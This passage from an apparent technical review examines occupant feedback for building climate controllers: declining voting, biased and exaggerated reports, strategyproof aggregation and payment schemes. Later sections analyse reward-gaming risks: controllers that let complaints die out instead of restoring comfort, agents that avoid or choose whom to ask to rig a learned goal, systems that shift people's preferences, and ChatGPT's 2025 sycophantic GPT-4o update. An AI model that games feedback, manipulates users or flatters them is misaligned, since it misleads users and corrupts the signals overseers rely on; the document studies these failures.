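Several research groups have recorded occupants' votes without using them for control, which makes it easier to see how people report when they haven't been asked to train a controller.

### Who votes and how often

*Occupants' Interaction With an Occupant Voting System* describes a wall panel with five buttons, labelled "Too Cold", "Too Warm", "Draught", "Stuffy" and "Fine". Researchers mounted it in three office buildings in Denmark and the United States for up to seven months. Occupants cast between 0.18 and 1.65 votes per person per day, depending on the building and the length of the study.

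According to the same paper, earlier studies lasting less than 30 days collected more than three votes per person per day, while those lasting over 100 days collected fewer than about 0.1. At 0.1 votes per person per day, an office of 20 people produces two votes a day. A two-week trial can therefore be a very misleading guide to how much data a permanent system would have.

In a Danish office with about 110 occupants, the share of survey respondents who said they voted daily fell from 25% to about 6% during the study. Many switched to voting weekly, and about 10% never voted. Actual participation was probably lower, because only 27 to 35% of the occupants answered the monthly surveys, and those who didn't answer may well have skipped voting too. The researchers could not check this because the voting panel did not identify voters.

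A similar decline occurred in homes. Callegaro and Albatici (2023), in *Integration of occupant voting systems and smart home platforms*, gave five households in Italian public housing buttons for "cold", "fine" and "hot". They explained the project once and sent no reminders. Voting declined in four of the five flats. In the fifth, a technical problem led to a second survey in summer, which may have reminded the family to vote. Voting picked up again as the next winter approached.

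The campus programme at Davis received 900 votes a month for its first two months, then votes gradually declined. When the university added a phone app alongside the website, participation rose, mostly among staff. Staff made up 42% of app users but only 4% of website users, so the choice of interface affected who reported their comfort.

Disappointment may explain some of the decline. Sanguinetti and colleagues surveyed 46 Davis users, 89% of whom expected their room to become more comfortable after they voted. A few complained that nothing had happened, and one threatened to stop. The survey only covered people who had voted in the first half of 2016, so it missed anyone who had given up before then. In the Danish office, 18 respondents asked for some sign that their votes had been used. Loss of novelty could also explain the decline, and neither study separated the two causes.

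### Comfort often goes unreported

Discomfort was by far the most common reason for voting at Davis, although 16% of the surveyed users said they voted when they were bored. In the Danish office, "Fine" still accounted for half of the 3,177 votes, probably because people walked past the panel every day and could easily press it. But "Fine" votes declined significantly over time, while "Too Cold" votes rose slightly as the office got cooler.

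If comfortable people lose interest in voting first, a building can appear to get worse when nothing has changed. Suppose 60 of 200 occupants are cold and 140 are comfortable. If half of the cold people and a tenth of the comfortable ones vote, the system receives 30 "cold" votes and 14 "fine" votes. Cold people are 30% of the occupants but cast 68% of the votes. If the comfortable people then vote half as often, that share rises to 81%.

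In the Danish office, about 80% of survey respondents were satisfied with the temperature, while about 60% of the votes were "Fine". The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the different questions and scales, but it would also appear if uncomfortable people voted more often.

The votes were more reliable for detecting large changes. In two offices, the researchers raised or lowered the temperature by about 1.5 °C for a week. On some days, up to 90% of the votes were "Too Warm" in the heated office or "Too Cold" in the cooled one, and 70 to 80% of survey respondents also reported being too warm or too cold. A controller could use such votes to detect that an office is too warm or too cold, even if it can't determine how many people are affected.

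### When a press is not a separate vote

Between 27 and 60% of presses on the panels came in rapid series, with presses no more than a second apart. In the Danish office, one series of 24 presses used only "Too Warm" and "Stuffy". The researchers considered such repetition useful because it could express a strong opinion. They classed a series of 26 presses at a university building in Pittsburgh as "ill-willed" because it used every button. Such misuse was more common there, where many students came and went without knowing what the panel was for.

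Some people may have doubted that the panel was working, because it gave no light or sound. An earlier study that the researchers cite found about three times as many repeated presses when a voting app gave no immediate confirmation. A controller that counts every press gives one person as much weight as 24 people, whatever the reason for the repeated presses.

The panel's location also affects what the votes measure. Most people voted when they happened to walk past, with a peak around lunch. Many votes came a few seconds apart, probably from groups of colleagues. Someone who has just been walking may feel warmer than at their desk, and the same may be true of everyone in a group.

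People who answer sincerely can still misidentify what is making them uncomfortable. In the first two Danish offices, all but one of the people who reported a draught in the surveys also reported feeling cold, although the researchers measured little air movement except near some windows. A controller that responded by reducing the airflow might leave them just as cold.

### Different votes at the same temperature

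Jayathissa, Quintana and colleagues (2020), in *Humans-as-a-sensor for buildings*, collected more votes per person by asking people on a smartwatch. For two weeks, 30 people in Singapore answered whether they wanted it warmer, cooler or unchanged, both when the watch vibrated and when they moved to a new place. They also answered questions about light and noise, and gave 4,378 sets of answers in total, about 146 each.

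People had stable tendencies, with some nearly always content and others often wanting it cooler. But all three answers occurred at any given temperature. The best model predicted 64% of thermal votes correctly. It used heart rate, temperature near the wrist, the room and the person's past votes, but no readings from the building's sensors. Models that relied on the time and those sensors did worst.

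This overlap could come from combining 30 people with different preferences, so it does not by itself show that individuals are inconsistent. Models trained on one person's votes did worse than models trained on everyone's, but this is also weak evidence of inconsistency, because only 1,474 sets of answers could be matched to sensors, leaving about 30 per person for training. The shift in one person's comfortable range during the heat-flux experiment, described in the background, is clearer evidence.

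One of the Italian households, a mother and son, always pressed "cold", even in conditions that other households called fine or hot. This looks like a constant bias, but there are other explanations. Their flat was in the building with the highest heating demand, and cold walls can make a room feel colder than its air temperature. They may also have pressed a button only when they were cold. If they simply like a warmer home, their votes are an accurate guide to heating their own flat but a poor one for the other four.

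### How workplace culture affects reporting

In *Office occupants as active actors in assessing and informing comfort*, Romero Herrera, Doolaard and colleagues (2018) compared two offices with different working cultures. One was a consultancy in Amsterdam, where employees largely decided when and where they worked and took part voluntarily. The other was a property company in London with fixed desks and a formal hierarchy, where secretaries asked people to participate. The researchers recruited 50 people and suggested that they report three times a day. After some withdrew and others reported fewer than five times, 32 remained, with 461 reports over 11 working days.

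In Amsterdam, reporting was sporadic and declined slightly. Fewer than a quarter of the active participants supplied half of the reports. In London, people kept to a steady schedule, and it took more than 40% of them to supply half. The difference extended to how warm they said they felt:

| | Amsterdam | London, cooler rooms | London, warmer rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature | 21.9 °C | 22.4 °C | 24.6 °C |
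| Votes on the warm side | 47% | 30% | 24% |
| Neutral votes | 39% | 46% | 60% |
| Votes on the cold side | 14% | 24% | 16% |

The Amsterdam employees reported feeling warm about twice as often as people in the London rooms, which were nearly 3 °C warmer. Romero Herrera and colleagues suggest that people who felt responsible for their workplace paid more attention to small changes, while the London staff mainly wanted to follow instructions.

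Clothing or getting used to a warm office could also explain the difference. The app may have contributed too, because it filled in each person's previous answers to save time, so someone reporting out of duty could submit "neutral" again without thinking. Two buildings are too few to separate these causes, but the comparison suggests that a comfort model copied from one workplace may not suit another. A full set of regular reports may also contain less information than it seems to.

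### Cobot's dwindling rewards

In all of these studies, people judged a room. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues instead recorded what happened when users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world where people met and talked, could directly reward and punish a learning agent called Cobot. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, introducing two users, raising a topic, or starting a "roll call", a word game in which users declare that they agree with a statement. Users could type a command to reward or punish it. Hugging or spanking it counted as weaker feedback.

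Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every 20 actions. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, whom the researchers call User M, gave it 594 times, or 19% of the total. Some feedback was also credited to the wrong action, because Cobot had older functions that replied to users, and when someone rewarded a reply, the algorithm credited the latest learned action instead.

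Isbell and colleagues expected a few people to do most of the training, so they built a separate model for each user and combined the models of whoever was present. User M's preferences therefore affected the choices only when User M was there. User M's model chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S gave feedback 69 times, and the resulting model chose comments on the mood of the room 38% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. For most users, the model's choices stayed close to random because the users had either given too little feedback or had no strong preference.

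Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, but so did the total amount of feedback, counting both rewards and punishments. The falling reward may therefore not mean that Cobot was getting worse, as it normally would for a learning agent. If users had become unhappy and kept responding, punishments should have replaced the missing rewards.

Isbell and colleagues give two explanations. Users' tastes changed, because a joke that was fun at first became annoying, and satisfied users stopped bothering to respond. The records of Users M and S support the second explanation, since both gave less feedback as Cobot learned what they had rewarded, but the logs can't rule out that they grew tired of Cobot. The researchers therefore stopped relying on average reward and checked whether the learned choices matched each user's past feedback. They did for Users M and S, which shows that the algorithm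 learned from the feedback. It doesn't show that the users still enjoyed the result.

### What pooling can and cannot fix

*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists accuracy, availability, drift, bias and delay among the ways human feedback varies. The first four correspond to random error, missing responses, drift and constant bias in the voting records. Collecting more votes may not correct all four faults.

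Suppose a controller estimates a group's preferred temperature by averaging the temperatures that people ask for. The table takes each fault separately.

| Fault | Example | Typical error after 10 votes | After 1,000 votes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Each report is off by about 2 °C in either direction | 0.6 °C | 0.06 °C | More votes |
| Constant bias | People vote after climbing the stairs and ask for 1 °C too little | 1 °C | 1 °C | Comparison with an independent measure |
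| Drift | The preferred temperature rises steadily by 3 °C while the votes come in | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | More weight on recent votes |
| Missing responses | Half the group wants 21 °C, half wants 23 °C, and the first half votes three times as often | 0.5 °C | 0.5 °C | Prompts to people who seldom vote |

Only random error shrinks as votes accumulate. The same is true of a simple majority vote. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right about whether a room is too warm, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

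$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84$$

With 25 people, the share of correct results rises to 98%. But if one person presses the button five times, the result is still right only 70% of the time.

Pooling votes can be harmful when people share a bias. Suppose sunlight falls on the panel, so that each person who stops there has only a 40% chance of judging the rest of the room correctly. A majority vote among five people is then right 32% of the time, and one among 25 people only 15%, even though the larger vote looks more convincing. A minimum turnout, like the one in the Singapore trial, does not prevent this.

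### Recent votes and prompted votes

Giving recent votes more weight reduces the effect of drift but leaves more random error. Suppose the 3 °C rise in the table takes six months, with ten votes a month and a random error of 2 °C in each. An average of all 60 votes has a typical error of about 1.5 °C, nearly all of it from outdated votes. Using only the last month's votes reduces this to about 0.7 °C. Using only the last week's raises it to about 1.3 °C, because two or three votes are too few to average out the random error.

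A vote's weight should also depend on its age, not just on how many votes have followed it. In TAMER, with a step size of 0.01, an old signal's influence halves after about 69 new signals. Someone who votes five times a day takes two weeks to give that many, while someone who votes once a month takes almost six years.

Prompting occupants can show how many of them feel cold or comfortable but don't vote. In the building with 200 occupants, a designer who knew that half of the cold people and a tenth of the comfortable ones voted could divide the vote counts by these rates to get 30/0.5 = 60 cold people and 14/0.1 = 140 comfortable ones. The designer could estimate the rates by asking a random sample of occupants how they feel and whether they have voted, but would have to repeat the survey because the rates change as people lose interest.

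The London employees found e-mail reminders useful, but those in Amsterdam said the reminders made no difference to how often they reported. Prompts can make answers more favourable, as they may have done in the virtual-reality workshop.

### Learning from unreliable teachers

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often simulated teachers gave advice and how consistent it was. More consistent advice improved the agents' reward considerably. Giving advice more often made little difference, and slightly reduced the reward when consistency was poor. This is a reason to fix a badly placed panel in a building before encouraging people to use it more.

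*CANDERE-COACH* (2024) presents a method that learned three tasks when up to 40% of the feedback was noise. If noise means a wrong answer, each signal is right 60% of the time, and it takes 25 independent votes to match the reliability of five votes that are each right 70% of the time. Repeated votes won't correct the errors if people always give the wrong answer in the same 40% of situations, so the errors also need to be scattered.

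When some people are more reliable than others, a controller can give their votes more weight. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the three is right 79% of the time, less often than the first person alone. The odds used in Advise lead to a better rule. The first person's vote multiplies the odds by 9, while the other two together multiply them by only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the controller should follow the first person whenever the other two disagree with them.

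The controller doesn't know these percentages in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) proposes a method that estimates each trainer's reliability during learning and uses the estimates to combine their feedback. This makes sense when everyone is judging the same task. But if four people in an office like 24 °C and one likes 21 °C, a method that judged reliability by agreement with the others would rate the fifth person as unreliable, even if that person accurately reported being too warm.

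Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, check feedback against a coded reward instead. Their algorithm, REPaIR, allows for a teacher who is reliable in some situations and consistently wrong in others. For each combination of state, action and feedback, it records the highest total reward of any episode in which that combination occurred. It then calculates its trust in positive feedback as

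$$t = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where R_best is the recorded total for this combination, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest totals recorded for any combination. For negative feedback, trust is 1 − t. The algorithm keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust, and discards the rest.

In a simulated sorting task, a program gave correct feedback in 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the states and wrong feedback in the others. The researchers added REPaIR to Advise, action biasing and control sharing, and set each method's level of trust in its teacher fairly high. Advise did at least as well with REPaIR as without it at all six levels of correct feedback, and the other two did so at five of the six. A small test with a robot arm, which got its feedback from a camera system, gave similar results. These tests are good evidence that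 REPaIR can correct consistent errors, which pooling can't do. But they didn't use human teachers, and the researchers chose the trust thresholds separately for each task and algorithm.

REPaIR also requires a correct coded reward, which building controllers usually lack. Suppose the reward is the negative of the day's electricity bill, and the recorded totals range from −6 to −2 dollars. An occupant approves of heating at 5 a.m., but only on cold days, when the bill is high anyway. If the cheapest of those days cost 5 dollars, trust in the approval is (−5 + 6)/4 = 0.25, and the algorithm would discard the approval under the thresholds that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used for Advise. If the cheapest day cost 5.90 dollars, trust would fall to 0.025, and the algorithm would count the approval as disapproval.

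## Incentives: exaggerated votes and controllers that suppress complaints

The methods for learning from unreliable teachers treat wrong feedback as a mistake, but an occupant can also give it on purpose, because a false report may bring a better temperature than a true one. Similarly, if a controller's objective includes a penalty for complaints, the controller can reduce that penalty either by making people comfortable or by getting uncomfortable people to stop complaining.

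### Three people and one thermostat

Three people share an office and would like it at 21, 22 and 25 °C. Each enters a temperature, and the controller uses the average. If they all answer honestly, the average is 22.7 °C. If the third person enters 32 °C instead, the average is (21 + 22 + 32)/3 = 25 °C, which is what that person wants.

The other two can exaggerate too. Suppose the app accepts answers from 18 to 30 °C. The first and second people ask for 18 and the third asks for 30, which brings the average to 22. Now nobody can get a better result by changing their own answer. The room ends up at a reasonable temperature, but a controller trained on these answers would treat two people as preferring 18 °C and one as preferring 30 °C.

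Setting the room to the median, or middle, answer removes the reason to exaggerate. With honest answers, the median is 22 °C. The third person can't raise it by giving a higher figure, and an answer below 22 would only make the room colder. The first person can't lower it, because any answer up to 22 leaves it unchanged and a higher one makes the room warmer.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin studied such rules for single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it. He considered rules that use only the stated favourites, treat everyone alike, and never choose a temperature when everyone would prefer another one. He proved that with n people, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their n stated favourites and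 n − 1 fixed temperatures that the designer chose in advance.

A building's owner can use the fixed answers to favour lower energy use without encouraging anyone to lie. With two fixed answers at 20 °C, the office gets the median of 20, 20, 21, 22 and 25, which is 21 °C. If there is one fixed answer at each end of the permitted range, the two cancel out and leave the ordinary median.

| Rule | Result with honest answers | Third person's best answer | Result with that answer |
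|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 22.7 °C | 32 °C | 25 °C |
| Average, with answers limited to 20–26 °C | 22.7 °C | 26 °C | 23 °C |
| Median | 22 °C | 25 °C, the truth | 22 °C |
| Median with two fixed answers at 20 °C | 21 °C | 25 °C, the truth | 21 °C |

Discarding the highest and lowest answers before averaging doesn't stop people from exaggerating. Suppose five people want 20, 21, 22, 24 and 25 °C. The trimmed average is 22.3 °C. If the person who wants 24 asks for 30, the rule discards the 30 and keeps the 25, so the average rises to 22.7 °C. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, showed mathematically and in an experiment that voters keep exaggerating under such rules unless the trimming is extreme. The most extreme trimming leaves only the median.

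### What the median leaves out

Moulin's result assumes that each person votes once. If the third person votes three times, the votes are 21, 22, 25, 25 and 25, and the median rises from 22 to 25 °C. The Danish office panel could not prevent repeat voting because it did not identify voters.

The result also covers only a single decision, while people share an office for years. A designer might want to compensate those who keep losing by giving their votes more weight after each day the room was far from the temperature they asked for. The third person would then have a reason to ask for 30 °C every day, because a larger gap would give their later votes more weight, even though each day's vote is strategyproof on its own.

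The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Someone whose joints hurt at 22 °C has no more influence than someone who would slightly prefer 25 °C. If three people always want 21 °C and two always want 24 °C, the median is 21 °C every day, so the same two people are always cold. *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings* warns that majority votes, averages, trimmed averages and medians can all be unfair to some occupants. In a survey after their Hong Kong experiments, Lam and colleagues found that people worried more about being left out when the system set the temperature of a shared room than about the system recording their preferences.

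Choosing one person's answer at random each day would also be strategyproof, and would give the two cold people their 24 °C on 40% of days. But in an office of five, one person who likes 28 °C would make everyone else too hot about once a week.

### When persistence counts as strong feeling

TAMER lets a trainer press a key several times for emphasis. This is harmless with one trainer, but when two occupants disagree, whoever presses more gets more influence over the controller.

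Suppose one occupant rates a warm room +1 and another rates it −1. If both respond equally often, TAMER's prediction settles around zero. If the first responds five times as often, it settles around (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the agent treats warmth as desirable. If the first presses five times within one time step, TAMER can count the presses as a single signal of +5. When that signal alternates with the other occupant's −1, the average is 2. Neither average measures how uncomfortable anyone is, and both give an occupant who has learned how the system works a reason to keep pressing.

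Suman, Etemad and Rivest (2021), in *Potential Impacts of Smart Homes on Human Behavior*, studied unequal feedback in a simulated home. The home used Q-learning and lost one point whenever a simulated occupant corrected its temperature or humidity. In a test with two occupants, one made 11 corrections without the smart home and the other made six. With it, they made five and three. Suman and colleagues conclude that the home became biased towards the occupant who gave more feedback. But corrections fell by roughly half for both occupants, so these figures are weak evidence of bias.

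### Paying for influence

A payment can limit exaggeration while still letting people express how strongly they feel. In *Incentive compatible mechanism for coordinated temperature control in multi-occupant buildings*, Gupta, Kar and colleagues (2015) start from the fact that a building's owner can measure the cost of energy, but only the occupants know how much they value comfort.

The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Everyone states what each option is worth to them, the system chooses the option with the highest total, and people pay for any loss that their participation causes the others. Suppose the choice is between 22 and 24 °C, and the warmer setting is worth 40 cents less to the first person, 30 cents less to the second and 90 cents more to the third. The total gain is 20 cents, so the system chooses 24 °C and the third person pays the 70 cents that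 the others lose. Claiming a gain of 5 dollars would not change the result or the payment. If the third person's true gain were only 50 cents, exaggerating it enough to change the result would mean paying 70 cents for something worth 50.

In *smartSDH*, Konstantakopoulos, Hamilton and colleagues (2020) tested a version of this mechanism for five months with 27 people in an open-plan university office, using lighting instead of temperature. Participants chose one of three brightness levels and stated how many points, from 0 to 100, they would give up per hour to have it instead of each of the other two. They could vote only while they were in the office, which the system checked using their browser's location data.

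In this version, the system paid everyone instead of charging them. Person i received points at the rate

$$p_i = n\lambda_{\max} - \sum_{j \neq i} \hat\lambda^{\,j}_x$$

Here n is the number of people, λ_max is 100 points, and λ̂ʲₓ is the cost that person j reports for the chosen setting x. The sum leaves out person i's own cost. Subtracting that cost gives nλ_max minus the group's total cost, so each person does best when the group does best. In theory, this makes honest reporting the best strategy and leaves everyone better off than with the usual lighting.

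On a five-point scale, participants' average rating of the lighting fell from 3.44 in the first seven weeks to 2.94 in the next eight and 2.96 in the last seven. Satisfaction with the rewards fell from 3.57 to 3.16, then rose to 3.24. Some participants said they were too busy to keep reporting their preferences. The study had no comparison group, so the lower ratings could also reflect the loss of novelty. Lighting used 35% less energy than it would have at the office's normal full brightness.

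The experiment doesn't establish that people were honest. One participant began by objecting to both dimmer settings and got the dimmest. Later this person reported being more willing to accept the middle one, and Konstantakopoulos and colleagues explain that compromising had produced brighter light. If so, the participant was adjusting their reports to get a better result, which a strategyproof rule should make pointless.

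The rewards may have weakened the incentive to be honest. Participants could win gift cards in a lottery, with chances proportional to the points in their accounts. Under the formula, someone who exaggerated how bad a setting that was going to win anyway was for them would reduce everybody else's points but not their own, and so improve their odds. The exaggeration would also delay the next lottery, which was held only when the group's total reached a threshold. The proof that people do best by being honest assumes that they care only about their own points.

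In *Policy Design for Controlling Set-Point Temperature of ACs in Shared Spaces*, Tushar, Tao and colleagues (2016) tested a payment rule for room temperature. The rule, introduced in *A Fair and Budget-Balanced Incentive Mechanism for Energy Management in Buildings*, makes people who get the temperature they want compensate those who don't. It also charges the group for any extra energy, so the building's owner doesn't have to subsidise it. Thirty people took part, working in groups of five for five hours in a small meeting room in Singapore. Every half hour, they reported how much they would pay, or want to receive, for a room one degree cooler, one degree warmer or unchanged. In the second half of the session, they could also see the expected payments.

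In the examples that Tushar and colleagues give, the rule chose 24 °C instead of the usual 22 °C, which lowered the electricity cost and raised the group's total comfort. But they measured comfort by what participants said they would pay, so anyone who exaggerated would also have raised the measured comfort. The claim that participants answered truthfully is based on the mathematics of the rule, and the experiment did not check whether they did.

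Tushar and colleagues suggest that people in a real office could pay from an account of virtual company money that also determines their priority when they book rooms. An exaggerated vote would then lower a person's priority for rooms later, which addresses the problem of repeated votes. Payments also let people show how strong their need is, but only if everyone has enough credit to do so. Someone who needs warmth for a medical reason might run out first.

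### The price of strategyproof learning

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the same problem for agents that learn from people's comparisons, as language models do. In their model, k people with different preferences each compare pairs of behaviours, and any of them can answer as if they had preferences other than their own. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average value to the group.

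They proved that existing methods for learning from diverse groups are not strategyproof. For one of these methods, they constructed a case in which a single dishonest person makes the policy almost worthless to the group. This person disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about. Because of how the algorithm combines answers, the exaggeration gives this person much more influence over the features that do matter.

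Preventing such manipulation entirely is expensive. If W is the group's average value, π̂ the policy that a strategyproof algorithm learns and π* the best policy, then in the worst case

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac{1}{k}$$

With five people, no strategyproof algorithm can guarantee more than 20% of the best possible result, and with 20 people no more than 5%, however much data it has. The proof treats the algorithm as a voting rule and applies a classic theorem about voting. If people may have any preferences, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed person or always choose between the same two options. A rule that follows one person may serve nobody else, and a rule limited to two options may have only options that are bad for everyone.

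Preferences about temperature are usually single-peaked, so this result does not apply to thermostats and the median works. The 1/k limit matters more when people judge a controller's whole behaviour, including noise, draughts, cost and how often the temperature changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a compromise that is approximately strategyproof. Their algorithm estimates each person's preferences separately, with a margin of error. It then takes the median of the estimates for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic values within the margins. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per person, so four times as many answers roughly halve it. If each person answered once every ten days, a rate that long-running voting systems have often failed to reach, collecting 100 answers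 from each would take almost three years.

The guarantee also requires that the controller can vary each feature's average level independently. Even a simple thermostat doesn't meet this condition. A preference for 22 °C can be written as −(T − 22)², which equals 44T − T² plus a constant. The algorithm's linear model treats T and T² as separate features, but a controller can't choose the temperature and its square independently. For one shared temperature, the ordinary median is simpler and better supported.

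### Fewer complaints without more comfort

Even when occupants vote honestly, a controller can save money by leaving them uncomfortable until they stop complaining. In the simulated office described earlier, the controller was charged 50 cents per complaint and could save 72 cents a day by keeping the room one degree cooler. Suppose the cooler room leads to four complaints on the first day, and complaints then fall by 20% each day as people give up. The controller would receive at most 4/0.2 = 20 complaints over the winter, costing it 10 dollars, while keeping the room warm for 100 days would cost 72 dollars.

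A far-sighted agent therefore does best by ignoring the complaints, although the occupants are as cold on the last day as on the first. A myopic agent would warm the room on the first day, because four complaints cost 2 dollars and the heat costs only 72 cents. With enough experience, the far-sighted agent can learn that complaints decline in a cool room, even if it has no model of the occupants' discouragement.

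People may well behave this way, like the Davis user who threatened to stop voting. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, Liang, Say and colleagues (2025) found that their controller's measured cost fell when the simulated occupant complained less readily.

Building managers can do the same thing without any learning algorithm. EnergyCut's *How to stop people changing the thermostat* describes a company where staff had a false dial marked from 18 to 30 °C, while the real control, kept elsewhere, allowed only 22 to 24 °C. The page gives no data on the results. A feeling of control can make people more comfortable, so such a dial might help until they discover it is false. But their adjustments would no longer change the temperature, and fewer complaints would not show that the temperature was right.

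### Choosing whom to ask

A controller can also influence feedback through when it collects it. An occupant might ask for 20 °C just after climbing the stairs and for 23 °C half an hour later at a desk. If the controller's goal is to deliver the requested temperature as cheaply as possible, asking just after the climb saves three degrees of heating, or 2.16 dollars a day at the same prices. Tekler and colleagues' active learning method also selects when to ask occupants, but energy costs don't affect the timing.

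Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analysed this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) for agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises reward asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so reduced the reward by 1 whatever the career, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1.

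They call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it should expect to learn. By their stricter standard, a process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. A process can fail this standard without being riggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game and rewards it for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

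Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid, where an agent had to walk to a parent to ask, then to some money or a stethoscope. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They compared a standard agent with one whose goal was fixed as "what the mother would say if asked", and scored both by the mother's answer.

| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Agent with the fixed question |
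|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother although the answer is certain, scores 9.5 | Goes straight to the money, scores 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money, scores −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope, scores 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer, scores 2.45 on average | Asks the mother, scores 5.0 on average |

The middle row is most relevant to buildings. The standard agent learned to avoid a question whose answer would have made its task less rewarding. A heating controller that could switch off the prompts in a cold room might similarly learn to do so.

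Fixing the question in advance would remove this incentive. A designer could define an occupant's preference as the answer they would give at their desk at randomly chosen times, and not let the controller change those times. But this limits what people can correct later, and live feedback is useful largely because people can change their minds. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

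### Changing what people want

Occupants' preferences can themselves depend on the controller. Someone who likes 23 °C today might come to like 21 °C after a month in a cooler room. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, the reward therefore depends on the person's current state of mind θ, which the agent's actions can change. If the agent adds up people's judgments as they make them, it maximises

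$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In their main example, a recommender system can show a user conspiracy theories. The user hates the first one, which earns −100, but it makes him a believer, and he values each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Any agent that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he would originally have objected.

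A shorter planning horizon would prevent that conversion but would encourage other kinds of influence. A short-sighted recommender shows clickbait because it gets the most clicks now, while a far-sighted one avoids it because users later lose trust and click less. In a building, a controller rewarded for approval over the next few minutes might send a blast of cold air that feels good at first but leaves the room too cold. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

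They list TAMER among the methods that implicitly maximise this sum. TAMER does learn from judgments that people make at the time, but the original agent is myopic, so it fits better under the myopic objective, which they list separately. It has no incentive to annoy an occupant today to make them easier to please next month.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a problem with each. For the person who likes 23 °C, an objective based on initial preferences would keep the room at 23 °C even if the person later came to prefer 21 °C for unrelated reasons. One based on final preferences would favour cooling the room at once, since the person will eventually approve. A third would allow only behaviour that the person would prefer to inaction under every set of preferences they might come to have. This is safer, but it may leave the controller unable to do anything. The choice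 between these objectives can't be settled by mathematics alone. Getting used to a cooler room saves energy and may do no harm, so it depends on whether the person would accept the change if someone explained it.

Suman and colleagues' smart home is a limited test of whether such influence arises in practice. Their simulated occupants learned when to rest, watch television or exercise, and corrected the temperature and humidity when uncomfortable. The researchers expected trouble when an occupant's rewards differed from those of the average occupant they had designed the home for.

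For the average occupant, the home reduced the mean number of steps spent on corrections from 21 to 11. For a second occupant with slightly different preferences, the mean fell from 13 to 8. For a third, who also gained a reward for leaving uncomfortable conditions, it rose from 26 to 36, and this occupant began to abandon activities before finishing them. The home did change the third occupant's behaviour, but it also lost more points, because it was penalised for every correction. This looks like a failure to learn the occupant's preferences. Evidence of manipulation would require corrections to fall while discomfort stayed the same or rose.

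### Thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT

Training on approval can go wrong, as happened with one deployed system. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the causes. OpenAI trains the model by reinforcement learning with a weighted combination of reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes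 prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

Testing failed partly because it relied on similar evidence. Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

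Carroll and colleagues had described a year earlier how training on people's comparisons can reward a language model for winning them over by flattery or by hiding information. In the ChatGPT case, training made highly rated answers more likely, and some of those answers were flattering. This could happen without the model planning to manipulate anyone.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users come to dislike, but it would not help with flattery that changes users until they are satisfied with it, which Carroll and colleagues warn about in far-sighted agents.

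### Defences and how well people have tested them

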